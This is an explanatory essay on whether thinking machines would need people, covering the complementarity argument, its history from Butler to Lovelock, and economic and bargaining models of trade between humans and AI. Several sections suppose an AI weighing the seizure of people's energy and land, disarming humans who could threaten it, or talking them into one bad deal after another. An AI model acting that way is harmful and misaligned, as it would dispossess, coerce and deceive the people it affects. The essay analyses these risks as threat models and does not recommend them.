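# Would thinking machines need people? The complementarity argument for partnership and the case for machine independence

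## The argument that thinking machines would need people

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that would otherwise require human thought, such as translating a letter, writing software or proving a theorem. Many recent systems are AI agents, which complete tasks by taking a series of actions with tools such as a web browser, whereas earlier programs only answered questions. All of these systems run on compute, the computing capacity that chips, data centres and electricity provide. As they improve, a question that people have asked about machines since the steam age becomes more important: what will happen to people if machines come to think as well as humans do, or better?

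Some writers expect thinking machines to replace people, while others expect a lasting partnership. Many in the second group make the complementarity argument, which holds that humans and machines have different strengths, so machines would still need humans no matter how capable the machines became. The argument has more steps than it appears to, and its defenders rarely set them all out.

1. Humans and machines have different strengths.
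2. The differences last, even as machines improve.
3. Because of the differences, each side gains from the other.
4. A machine that gains from people has reason to keep the partnership going.
5. The partnership is good for people.

Different premises need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can test whether people and machines have different strengths by giving the same task to people, to machines and to the two working together, but each experiment measures only the machines available at the time. Judging whether the differences will last requires evidence about trends and about the work that people still do for the AI industry, from making chips to repairing equipment. Economic models can show whether both sides would gain from working together, and they support the argument more than one might expect. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as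 the weaker one has a comparative advantage, meaning that it gives up less of value elsewhere by doing a particular task than the stronger one would.

Decision theory and evolutionary models can both be used to study what a machine has reason to do. Decision theory studies how an agent with given goals should choose, and evolutionary models describe what kinds of machine would spread. Tests and incidents with current systems add some direct observation. None of this requires a view about machine feelings, because it is enough to treat an AI's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does, as Mohseni (2026) does in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*.

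The last premise is probably the easiest to get wrong, though it looks like a formality. A farmer has every reason to keep his hens, but we can't infer from that how well the hens live. Bargaining models are relevant because they predict how two parties divide what they produce together. Mohseni borrows the term "mutualism" from biology for a relationship that benefits both partners, and tests the human side by whether people are better off than they were before AI.

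### Three senses of independence

The opposing view is that machines will become independent of people. "Independent" can mean at least three things, and writers on both sides don't distinguish between them.

A machine has operational independence if it works without step-by-step human instruction, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it cleans the floors while its owner is at the office. Material independence is much harder to achieve, because machines would have to maintain, power and reproduce themselves without human labour. The vacuum cleaner is far from it, since a factory built it and its owner pays for the electricity and empties the dust. A dandelion has it, because it feeds itself, seeds itself and grows back after mowing. A machine has independence of aims if it pursues ends that people did not give it or would not endorse. It could do this while still depending on people materially,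 just as a child who depends on her parents for everything can be sent out for bread and come home with sweets.

So a thing can have any one of these without the others, and thinking without human input establishes only the operational kind. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a report by the AI company OpenAI that in September 2026 it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Nobody instructs that many agents line by line, but agents of one lineage can share chips and infrastructure, as Lo and Zhao point out, so a single fault can bring down many together. People do much of the work of restoring them, and OpenAI, rather than the agents, chose the problem.

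Someone who expects machine independence could reply that a machine that thinks well enough might work out how to build its own factories, or might come to act on goals of its own. That may be true, but it is a further claim about what thinking leads to, and it needs its own evidence. A machine that can design a chip factory still needs some way to get it built.

### From Butler to Lovelock

The complementarity argument goes back at least to June 1863, when the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym "Cellarius". The letter applied Darwin's theory, then less than four years old, to clocks and steam engines. Butler argued that machines evolve through their usefulness to people, as animals do through natural selection. He predicted that machines would eventually overtake their makers, and that people would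 be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He professed not to see this as a great hardship. People generally treat their animals kindly, and he expected machines to treat people the same way because "their existence is as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals". People would deliver the young machines, feed them, nurse them when they broke down and make new machines from the dead ones. If humanity died out, the machines would suffer as badly as the British would if every animal in the country died and all foreign trade stopped.

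People who quote Butler's line about kindness tend to leave out the rest of his argument. He had already granted machines a growing "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he likened to human intellect, so he meant that they depended on people only materially. This dependence would last only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own. Butler thought they might, because people had an interest in building such machines and machinery already helped to make machinery. After promising kindness, he called for "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

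Butler's letter is partly a joke, and it is hard to say how much of it he meant. His comparison of people to farm animals is still the right one to worry about, because the kindness he described is an owner's, and an owner decides how many animals to keep and what to do with them. He explained why machines would keep people but only asserted that people would like it. Lo and Zhao, who open by quoting Butler, conclude from an evolutionary model that dependence favours helpful machines only if people direct their support to the machines that help them.

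Nearly a century later, J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) turned the idea into an engineering programme. His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larva feeds inside the tree's ovary. Licklider wanted human brains and computers to work together as closely as that. He described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices" that have many parallel channels and can change their plans when new information arrives, whereas computers are fast and accurate but perform only one or a few elementary operations at a time and keep to their programs. He had also logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures. He admitted that this was a sample of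 one, but it suggested that a machine could take over most of a researcher's day and leave the researcher the interesting part. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, judge the results and handle the rare emergencies for which no program had a routine, while computers would test the hypotheses against data and do the clerical work between decisions.

Licklider held that people and machines have different strengths and that both gain from partnership, but he did not expect the differences to last. People would set the goals "at least in the early years". To avoid a quarrel with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he defended partnership only for a fairly long interim. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider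 reckoned that this left five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he allowed that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

Licklider also did not count every job left to humans as partnership. In some automated systems of his day, the operators mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". He called such systems semi-automatic, meaning that their designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short. This passage is a problem for anyone who treats the human labour that AI still requires as evidence of symbiosis.

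By the late 1970s the computer pioneer John Kemeny, president of Dartmouth College, was describing a union of two living species, people and computers, each completely dependent on the other for survival. People would supply electricity and spare parts and see to the computers' reproduction, and computers would look after society's economic and social needs. This account of Kemeny's view comes from a critic, Robert Jastrow, then director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, in his *Time* magazine essay *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*. Jastrow wrote that "the partnership will not last very long," because computer power had risen tenfold every eight years since 1946, while the human brain had not changed in gross size for 100,000 years.

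Jastrow's growth curve is only a partial answer. Kemeny's computers needed people for electricity and spare parts, and a computer needs electricity however intelligent it is. The curve challenges a different exchange, in which people contribute intuition and machines contribute reasoning. To show that the whole partnership would end, Jastrow would have had to explain how machines would come to do the physical work, and he did not.

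Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer, took both sides at different times. The science site Hayadan prints two of his essays together in *The computer and the brain according to Asimov*. In the earlier one, he says he knows of no upper limit to a computer's intelligence and suggests that computers might take humanity's place, perhaps gently, by letting people die out and keeping a few as pets. In the later one, he looks forward to computers and people as different forms of intelligence that achieve more together than either could alone. He still grants that computers might someday show every skill of the human brain, though not in the foreseeable future.

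Asimov made the case for partnership at greater length in a 1983 lecture, which NASA published in *The Impact of Science on Society* (Burke, Bergman and Asimov, 1985). He said that intelligence comes in many varieties, and that his own did not extend to cars, as his mechanic had shown him. Computers are good at arithmetic, which he considered trivial, while brains are for insight, fantasy and putting old things together in new ways. Engineers might one day build a computer that could do all that too, but he saw no reason to bother. Wheels are faster than legs, he argued, yet nobody drives from the bedroom to the bathroom. He thought it would be just as wasteful to build an enormously complex computer to write stories when there were plenty of unemployed writers. He expected people and computers to go out to the stars together, and said, "They will need us as much as we need them."

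Asimov thus argued that the differences would last because of cost, and he was wrong about the cost. Companies have since built machines that write stories for next to nothing per story. He seems to have pictured a separate machine for each human talent, with that talent alone having to justify the machine's whole cost. A general system that writes stories also translates and writes software, so its makers can spread the cost over all these uses.

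Another weakness of the lecture is that it supports only half of Asimov's slogan well. Answering a question from the audience, he said that if every computer disappeared, no large industry could continue for long and the government could no longer collect income tax, which is good evidence that people need computers. To show that computers need people, he offered little beyond the observation that the two think differently, but two things can differ a great deal without either needing the other.

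In *Novacene* (2019), James Lovelock based the machines' need on conditions on the planet rather than on the human mind. Lovelock was the British scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things help keep Earth fit for life. He expected electronic beings that would think thousands of times faster than people, and he argued that too much heat would destroy them, as it would every other inhabitant of the Earth. Living things help keep the planet cool, so the machines would have reason to preserve them.

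This version has an advantage over Asimov's because it relies on no human skill, so no improvement in machine thinking can undermine it. But forests and plankton cool the Earth, while people have recently been warming it. On Lovelock's premises, a machine could therefore have good reason to keep the Earth green without having any reason to keep people on it. Lovelock himself compared how such beings would regard people to how people regard plants.

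### Three present-day hopes

Complementarity is now one of several hopes for a good life alongside very capable AI. Mohseni sorts these hopes into three quite different groups.

The first group expects people to remain necessary. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that most people may still have well-paid jobs even if AI is better than they are at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. He notes an exception: if energy can be turned into computing, it could be profitable to starve people in order to make more AI. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson values complementarity because it lets people "retain bargaining power in labor markets and in political decision-making". One can accept this reason for wanting complementarity without expecting it to last. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, thinks people will keep an edge over AI because they care about one another. His argument fits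 this group least well, because it is about people needing other people. If patients prefer a human nurse, that preference gives a machine that doesn't share it no reason to keep people around.

The second hope is that machines will stay subordinate. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks AI systems will be subservient however intelligent they become, because humans set their goals. The economist Robin Hanson relies on law rather than obedience. He argues that if all parties accept the same law, people can live on the income from what they own, much as pensioners do.

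The third hope is that machines will care about people. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell both address this. Hinton argues that an AI will replace humans unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. Russell proposes a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences but is uncertain what they are, and argues that it "will defer to human control actions". Researchers use the term alignment for the degree to which an AI system's aims match what people want. Mohseni represents alignment as a number between 0 and 1, where an AI at 0 gives people resources only as payment for what they supply, and an AI at 1 bases its choices only on human welfare.

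Only the first of these hopes is the complementarity argument. If people had nothing left to offer, LeCun's machines would still obey and Hinton's would still care, as a mother looks after a baby who does no work for her, but Smith's workers would lose their jobs. Mohseni groups the hopes differently because he asks whether anything can substitute for alignment. He puts need, obedience and law together, since each is supposed to give people a good outcome whatever the AI cares about, and treats care separately. When the question is whether machines would need people, obedience and law belong with care, since all three could hold even if machines needed nobody.

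## Economic models of trade between people and machines

Noah Smith's hope that people will keep well-paid jobs rests on comparative advantage, a principle economists have accepted since David Ricardo used it two centuries ago to explain trade between countries. The principle is probably the best support for the complementarity argument, because it doesn't require people to be better than machines at anything.

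### A worked example

Suppose a machine and a person can each do research and write reports, with the hourly output shown in the table.

| | Research per hour | or reports per hour | Research given up per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 units | 20 | 5 units |
| Person | 1 unit | 4 | 0.25 units |

The machine is 100 times as productive as the person at research and five times as productive at writing reports. But the machine gives up 5 units of research in the three minutes it takes to write a report, while the person gives up only a quarter of a unit to write one. If the person spends an hour writing 4 reports, the machine saves 12 minutes and can do 20 more units of research. If the machine gives the person 2 units for each report, the person ends the hour with 8 units instead of 1, and the machine keeps the other 12. Any rate between 0.25 and 5 units per report leaves both better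 off, and bargaining determines the rate within that range.

The top of the range caps the wage. The machine won't pay more than 5 units of research for a report that it could write itself at that cost, so an hour of human report-writing can earn at most 20 units. If research sells for $10 a unit, that comes to $200 an hour. If research becomes so plentiful that it sells for $0.10 a unit, the most the person can earn is $2 an hour, even though their productivity and comparative advantage haven't changed.

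Whether $2 an hour is a disaster depends on what other things cost. It still buys 20 units of research, so someone who wanted only research would be no worse off. But people also need food and housing, which require land and energy that machines may want too.

### Smith's case for scarce compute

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, starts with a venture capitalist called Marc, who types faster than his secretary but employs the secretary anyway, because time he spends typing is time he can't spend on deals. Smith thinks that limited compute could constrain AI in the same way that limited time constrains Marc. The world has a finite number of chips at any moment, and human brains and muscles don't use any of them.

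He gives the example of a one-hour medical appointment in which an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value and a human doctor produces $200. The same compute could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering, so using it for the appointment would lose $1,000. The patient therefore sees the human doctor, although the AI is five times better. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* applies this to radiologists, who would go on talking to patients and weighing up treatments because the compute that replaced them could be reading thousands of other scans. This works only while there are other scans to read, because once machines have read them all, the compute has no more valuable use.

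Readers told Smith that he underestimated how cheap compute would become. He replied that his argument holds however abundant compute gets, because more AI makes society richer, richer people want more of what AI produces, and so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising. In the worked example, this means the price of research stays near $10 a unit no matter how much of it the machines do. That may be true, but it depends on demand, not on comparative advantage, which would still exist at $0.10 a unit.

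Smith makes an important exception for energy. People and AI both need it, so the owners of AI might bid up its price until other people can't afford fuel or food. Smith points to farms that use most of the Colorado River's water while nearby households sometimes run short, and to cash crops that may have worsened a famine in India that killed millions in the late 1800s.

He doubts that it will come to this. Turning energy into chips is difficult, and the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years, so something other than energy may limit compute. He also expects governments to step in before people starve. When he reposted the essay in 2026, however, he gave the exception more prominence and called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy and land. He now argues that people will keep good jobs if something restrains the growth of data centres, and that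 governments must restrain it if the difficulty of making chips doesn't.

### Restrepo's model of abundant compute

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen if people developed artificial general intelligence (AGI) and compute grew without limit. By AGI he means computer systems that can do all economically valuable work, including physical work through machines that the systems control. Compute in his model is still finite at any given date, so using it for one thing means giving up another, as in Smith's account.

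In the model, people and machines can both contribute to any kind of work, and the amount of it that gets done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is the compute that the economy devotes to this work, and *α* is the compute it takes to replace one unit of human labour. AGI makes *α* finite for every kind of work, though it could still be very large. Matching a good therapist's warmth, for example, might take so much compute that automating therapy would be wasteful.

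Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't grow indefinitely without ever more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, feeding people, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. It might include hospitality, crafts, literature and, he suggests, academic economics.

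Restrepo's first result is that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Suppose machines did only research and left the reports to people, as Ricardo's principle might seem to imply they should, and nobody could use research until someone had written a report on it. Because the number of people is fixed, the number of reports would stay the same while research piled up. Eventually one more report would be worth more than 5 more units of research, and machines would start writing reports too. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's example with two countries and two goods requires only one country to specialise. When one country is much bigger than the other, it makes both goods, and its costs determine their relative prices.

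This turns the cap on wages in the worked example into the actual wage. Once machines write reports too, a report sells for what it costs a machine to write one. In general, Restrepo finds that wages in bottleneck work settle at

wage = *A* × CEU

where *A* is the value that a unit of compute produces and CEU, short for "compute-equivalent units", is the compute it would take to replace the worker in the task that is hardest to automate. In the worked example, a machine-hour is worth $1,000 when research sells for $10, and replacing an hour of the person's report-writing takes a fifth of a machine-hour, so the wage is $200.

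Restrepo finds that supplementary jobs pay less, even though machines may never take them and customers would keep getting richer. If waiters earned more than the cost of the compute that could replace them, restaurants would replace them. People keep this work only because so many of them are available to do it that their wages are low.

Since wages depend on the cost of replacing people, they don't keep up with the economy. If all work is bottleneck work, labour's share of income is

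*C* / (*Q* + *C*)

where *Q* is now all the compute in the economy and *C* is the compute it would take to replace the whole workforce. *Q* keeps growing and *C* doesn't, so the share falls towards zero. With ten machines for every person, the people in the worked example would receive about 2 per cent of all income. With a thousand machines each they would receive about 0.02 per cent, although they would still earn $200 an hour if the price of research held.

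By Restrepo's figures, that limit is a long way off. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹ (a 2023 figure). Eight billion brains would then have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all those computers. The gap could close sooner if machines need fewer operations than a brain to do a person's job.

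Restrepo also shows that total wages after AGI would be at least as high as in an economy with no compute, because otherwise output would rise if some workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before. This doesn't guarantee that wages would stay at today's level, since today's economy already uses computers and wages may include a premium for doing what computers can't. The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land is scarce too, workers in the zone without AI would have to compete for it. Restrepo replies that wages and rents together would still rise, but a worker who owns no land could still be worse off.

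Whether average wages would exceed today's depends largely on what limits automation. If the algorithms exist but compute is scarce, machines take over tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout the transition, although particular groups lose ground for a while. If compute is plentiful and companies are waiting for better algorithms, each advance can push total wages up or down. When an algorithm takes over the last task that only one group of workers could do, their pay drops at once to the cost of the compute that replaces them.

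In an earlier model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Smith summarises, human labour also remains highly complementary to machines until they learn the last task. Wages then collapse, though not to zero. This weakens the case for treating the high value of human skills today as evidence of a lasting partnership, because in both models workers can earn a large premium right up until machines can replace them.

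Restrepo extends his model to let machines also do science, and this version better supports Smith's optimism about pay. Scientific progress makes all compute more productive, which raises the value of the compute that each worker saves. Restrepo's formula then implies that wages in production keep rising as technology improves. Total output rises faster than wages, so labour's share still goes to zero. Smith could therefore be right that people will keep earning more, even if their work hardly matters to the economy.

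In *Discussion*, a published response to the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise the framework but question several of its assumptions. They doubt that compute could ever replace athletes, since people watch sport for the human struggle. This matters little to the model, because growth only requires machines to do enough of the other kinds of work. A more serious problem is the assumption of constant returns to scale, which means that doubling all the labour and compute doubles output. A shortage of rare earth minerals could limit growth whatever machines can do, and people may want no more of some goods.

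They are also much less confident that workers would benefit. They cite evidence that wages have tended to fall when automation took over workers' most expert tasks, and they worry that the owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power. Restrepo assumes that workers receive the full value of what they add to output, but powerful owners might not let that continue.

Their last criticism supports Smith's argument. Restrepo assumes that compute will keep growing, but the annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. The chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, though Thompson and colleagues think these chips face the same physical limits. If the cost of AI falls slowly enough, employing people could remain cheaper for a long time, and compute might stop growing before machines take over all bottleneck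 work. People would then keep their jobs because chips were expensive, which is not the reason Asimov had in mind.

### Horses and the cost of living

Even if comparative advantage guarantees everyone some work, it doesn't guarantee them a wage they can live on. The usual example is the horse. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) cites the economic historian Gregory Clark on Britain's working horses, whose number peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine had taken over much of their work. Clark writes that "there was always a wage at which all these horses could have remained employed", but it was too low to pay for their feed, let alone for breeding new ones. According to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, the number of horses has fallen by 40 per cent worldwide since 1890 and by 90 per cent in Europe.

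Smith says food was getting cheaper, and instead attributes the horses' decline to the city land their stables took up and the time they took from people. On either account, horses disappeared despite their comparative advantage in pulling things, because their upkeep cost more than their work was worth.

*On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to maximise output, but not what anyone earns for it. The essay notes that about 20 per cent of people in Africa are undernourished and 78 per cent cannot afford a healthy diet, though all of them must have a comparative advantage in something. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* describes a less extreme outcome, in which people keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of their current wages.

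Defenders reply that people aren't much like horses. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that humans are far from perfect substitutes for AI, so they can specialise, trade and become more productive, though it concedes that nothing guarantees higher wages. I don't think this distinguishes people from horses, which weren't perfect substitutes for engines either. A more important difference is that people can vote, and they own land, savings and, at present, the machines. In Restrepo's economy, someone who earned no wage could live very well on a small share of the income from compute. But that income would come from ownership, which could support people even if machines had no use for their work.

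### The cost of a slow partner

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that comparative advantage is a model whose simplifying assumptions fail in conditions too different from those it was made for. One assumption in the worked example is that trading takes no time. An hour of the person's report-writing saves the machine 12 minutes. If the machine has to spend more than 12 minutes explaining what it wants and checking the results, it would do better writing the reports itself.

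Now suppose the machine becomes 100 times faster at both research and reports. It still gives up 5 units of research for each report, so comparative advantage hasn't changed, but an hour of human work now saves it only about seven seconds. The person also still takes 15 minutes on a report that the machine could finish in two seconds, which delays any work that depends on the report.

A faster machine seems likely to check people's work faster, since it can do that alone. Its speed seems to help less with giving instructions and answering questions, because a conversation can't go faster than the human in it. The gains from trade can therefore disappear even though the conditions for comparative advantage still hold.

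### Would machines trade with us if we don't trade with ants?

Another common objection is that people don't trade with ants, so a vastly superior machine wouldn't trade with people. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that ants could do many things that people would gladly pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, looking for leaks inside walls and keeping other insects off crops. People couldn't get most of this work by force. She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and might work for $5, and that a colony could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria for that price. Light cleaning by people costs around $35 an hour. She argues that we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. AI systems can talk to us, so this obstacle wouldn't apply to them.

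Grace is right that a huge difference in power doesn't make the weaker side worthless, and the saying about ants shouldn't persuade anyone by itself. But she admits that the comparison overstates people's usefulness in another respect, because ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything that people can. We would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. She adds that this needn't happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people might keep some niche uses for a while.

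Simon Lermen, in *Comparative advantage and AI*, doubts that a shared language would be enough. In the discussion below the essay, he argues that ants couldn't understand a new job even if someone explained it to them, and that people might be just as unable to understand what a superintelligent machine wanted. Grace answers that useful deals don't need difficult concepts, since "Go over there and we won't kill you" would already help both people and ants. But that deal is an improvement only over killing the ants, and people who hope for a partnership with machines don't mean a deal of that kind.

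A commenter on Lermen's essay suggested mosquitoes as a better test. If people could offer them stored blood in return for never biting anyone, both sides would gain, and the trade would take fewer resources than exterminating every mosquito and dealing with the environmental damage. On this view, the obstacle to trade is that mosquitoes can't keep agreements, not the difference in power. One reply was that extermination has to be done only once, while the space and energy it frees remain useful indefinitely. Both points stand, because even if the two sides could keep an agreement, whether trade is the better option for the stronger side would depend on what it could do with the resources that the weaker side uses.

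### Replacement and property

Sotala and Yampolskiy had already argued that expecting AI to keep people around for the gains from trade means assuming that it lacks the will or the opportunity to eliminate them and replace them with a better trading partner. People do something similar to other species when they clear a forest to build houses.

In the worked example, an hour of human work is worth 12 minutes of the machine's time. The person needs land, food and energy for that hour and while asleep. If the same resources could run a second machine for more than 12 minutes, the first machine would get more reports by replacing the person than by trading, assuming that the replacement itself took little time and few resources. Smith's exception for energy follows the same logic, but in his version the owners of AI outbid other people for the resources instead of taking them.

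Stuart Armstrong's *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates the point with hamburgers and cat videos. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either one, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10, so both gain. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the energy the person spent on one. Trading is better for the AI than leaving the person alone, but taking the person's energy would be much better still.

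Armstrong calculates that if the person could make a hundred videos a day and the world lasted only that day, the AI would try to seize the energy even with one chance in fifty thousand of success. That threshold seems too low, because he leaves out the trade that the AI would lose by trying. A hundred swaps would save the AI 1,000 joules, and it could seize a million, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is better than about one in a thousand. Even at that threshold, trade gives people very little protection. A serious penalty for failure would raise the threshold, and Armstrong allows for this. He concludes that comparative advantage will make the AI trade with people who already have some way of protecting themselves, but provides no extra security to people who don't.

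Countries often trade with weaker neighbours without invading them. According to Armstrong, this is partly because most of a country's value is in its infrastructure and population, which an invader would have to spend time and effort rebuilding and winning over. This is a better argument for partnership than comparative advantage, because willing, skilled work is hard to seize. A machine that wanted people mainly for their skills would lose most of what it wanted by attacking them. This protection depends on how valuable those skills are, though, and in Restrepo's model the value of human work shrinks relative to everything else. If people still hold land and energy that machines could use, seizing those resources becomes more attractive relative to trade.

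Colonial history shows that trade and dispossession can happen together. When Lermen wrote that Europeans didn't trade much with Native Americans, a commenter corrected him by citing the fur trade, the deerskin trade and the use of wampum (shell beads) as legal currency in Massachusetts. Lermen replied that the trade was still very minor compared with the theft. However large the trade was, the profits from furs didn't stop Europeans from taking Native American land.

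Secure property rights wouldn't fully protect people either. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that a much smarter AI could respect those rights and still talk people into one bad deal after another until they had almost nothing left.

### Whose reasons are these?

In Smith's and Restrepo's accounts, these are reasons for people who own scarce compute to employ other people, not reasons for a machine to do so. Unlike Marc, who chooses to hire his secretary, the AI doctor doesn't choose to become an engineer. Smith assumes that people own AI and receive its profits, and he worries that AI might one day demand ownership of its own means of production. People also own the compute in Restrepo's model.

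By the same reasoning, a machine that controls its own compute and wants something people can supply has a reason to trade with them instead of ignoring them. The more it saves after paying and supervising them, the stronger that reason is. This doesn't mean the machine needs people. In Restrepo's model, every worker still saves some compute, but growth doesn't depend on any of them. He writes that "we would not be missed" in the world of AGI, whereas the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today.

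If a machine gave up nothing by keeping people around, saving even a few seconds of compute would be reason enough to continue trading with them. But people occupy land and use energy, and a machine that valued them only for their reports would not care who wrote the reports. Whether it had more reason to trade with people or to replace them would depend on what else it could do with their resources, how risky it would be to take those resources, and whether it cared about people for any other reason.

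## When being needed protects people in bargaining models

A machine can have good reason to keep people around and still give them very little. Their share depends on how the two sides divide what they produce together. According to bargaining theory, each side can count on doing at least as well as it would if the talks broke down, but that may be worse than it did before the two sides met.

Suppose a village lives on the 100 fish a day it catches in a river. A company builds a plant upstream, and its waste kills most of the fish. If the villagers refuse to work at the plant, they catch 40 fish a day and the company earns the equivalent of 40. If they take jobs there, the village and the company together produce the equivalent of 120. The villagers will accept any wage above 40, and the company will pay anything up to 80. If they split the gain from working together evenly, each side ends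 up with 60. Both do better than they would without a deal, but the villagers are worse off by the equivalent of 40 fish a day than they were before the company arrived.

A party's disagreement point is what it gets if bargaining fails. For the villagers this is 40, and the 100 fish they used to catch do not affect the result. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties will choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement points, which here means 60 each. Later versions allow for unequal bargaining power. If the company could take three-quarters of the gain, perhaps because it could wait longer for a deal, the villagers would get 50.

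Mohseni applies this to people and AI. Those who hope for a lasting partnership expect people to be better off than they were before AI, which corresponds to the 100 fish, but bargaining guarantees people only the equivalent of the 40.

### What an indifferent machine would pay

In Mohseni's model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. People get a share *x*, between 0 and 1, and the AI keeps the rest. People's payoff is

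*u*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*sx*)

where *s* is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. AI raises *s*, which means that people can reach 0.63 with a smaller share. Mohseni calls this share *x*ₕ, and with this formula it equals 1/*s*. As an illustration, if AI makes resources in human hands five times as productive, *x*ₕ is 0.2, so people need a fifth of the resources to live as well as they did before.

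The AI's output depends on whether people still work for it. People need at least a share *x̄* of the resources to keep supplying labour and running the institutions and infrastructure that the AI uses. If they get it, the AI produces *κ* units of whatever it wants for each unit of resources it keeps, where *κ* is its capability. If they don't, it produces only a fraction *θ* of that amount. This fraction ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing without people, to 1, where it loses no output without them. *θ* is much closer to a measure of material independence than of operational independence, since an AI that works without instructions but relies on people to build its chips could have a *θ* near 0.

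Now take an AI that doesn't care about people and gives them resources only as payment. If it pays them a share *x* and they work for it, it produces *κ*(1 − *x*). If it keeps everything and works alone, it produces *κθ*. It will therefore pay them at most 1 − *θ*. People gain only if they get more than *x*ₕ, and they can't work for less than *x̄*, so both sides can gain from a deal only if

*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ)

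If *x̄* is 0.1 and *x*ₕ is 0.2, as before, exchange can leave both sides better off only when *θ* is below 0.8. At *θ* = 0.9, the AI will give up at most 0.1 of the resources, which gives people a payoff of 0.39, compared with 0.63 before AI. People are still useful to this AI, because it would lose a tenth of its output without them. But their help is worth only a tenth of the resources, and they need a fifth. Comparative advantage can show that people add something, but a good partnership also requires that they add more than the resources needed to keep them as well off as before.

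Capability doesn't appear in the condition because it multiplies the AI's output equally with and without people. With *κ* = 1 and *θ* = 0.9, the AI can produce 0.9 alone and 1 with free human help. With *κ* = 1,000, it can produce 900 alone and 1,000 with help. In both cases, people add a tenth of the output produced with their help. A machine could therefore become a thousand times more capable without weakening people's position, as long as it depended on them just as much.

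### Bargaining power and threats

The condition shows only that a good deal is possible. Whether people get one also depends on the AI's bargaining power. Suppose the AI depends on people completely, so that *θ* is 0, and that people would lose half of their pre-AI payoff if bargaining failed. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, Nash's method gives people 36 per cent of the resources and a payoff of 0.84, well above the old 0.63. If the AI has almost all the bargaining power, it gives people only the 0.1 that keeps them working, and their payoff is 0.39 again.

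Two things could protect people from such an AI. If people lost nothing when bargaining failed, they would refuse any deal worth less than 0.63. And if their work required them to be healthy, educated and comfortable, *x̄* might be higher than *x*ₕ, so the AI would have to treat them well to get the work done.

Mohseni also tested 16,384 combinations of values for the model's parameters. In 62 per cent of them, a deal could benefit both sides without any alignment, but bargaining produced such a deal in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't estimates of how likely a good outcome is. But they show that the AI's bargaining power can prevent a mutually beneficial partnership well before the AI's independence makes one impossible.

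People may also have leverage because they can harm the AI. Mohseni writes *γ* for the loss they could impose on it if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources. A fully independent AI will leave people better off than before only if *γ* is greater than *x*ₕ. In the example, people would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of the AI's potential output.

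Threats of destruction give people less leverage over a more capable AI. If people can destroy 30 units of output, an AI that could produce 100 would lose 30 per cent, but one that could produce 1,000 would lose only 3 per cent. Mohseni doesn't count a relationship that depends only on such threats as a partnership, because the AI would do better if there were no people. The AI would also have a reason to disarm them.

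### Which people have the leverage

The analysis so far has treated people as a single bargainer, but in practice they compete with one another. Suppose several countries can supply the same chips to an AI. Each had a payoff of 0.63 before AI and would get 0.3 if it made no deal. If one country asks for 0.6, another can win the contract by asking for 0.5, and the undercutting stops only at 0.3. Mohseni proves that identical suppliers in this situation get only their disagreement payoff, however badly the AI needs what they sell.

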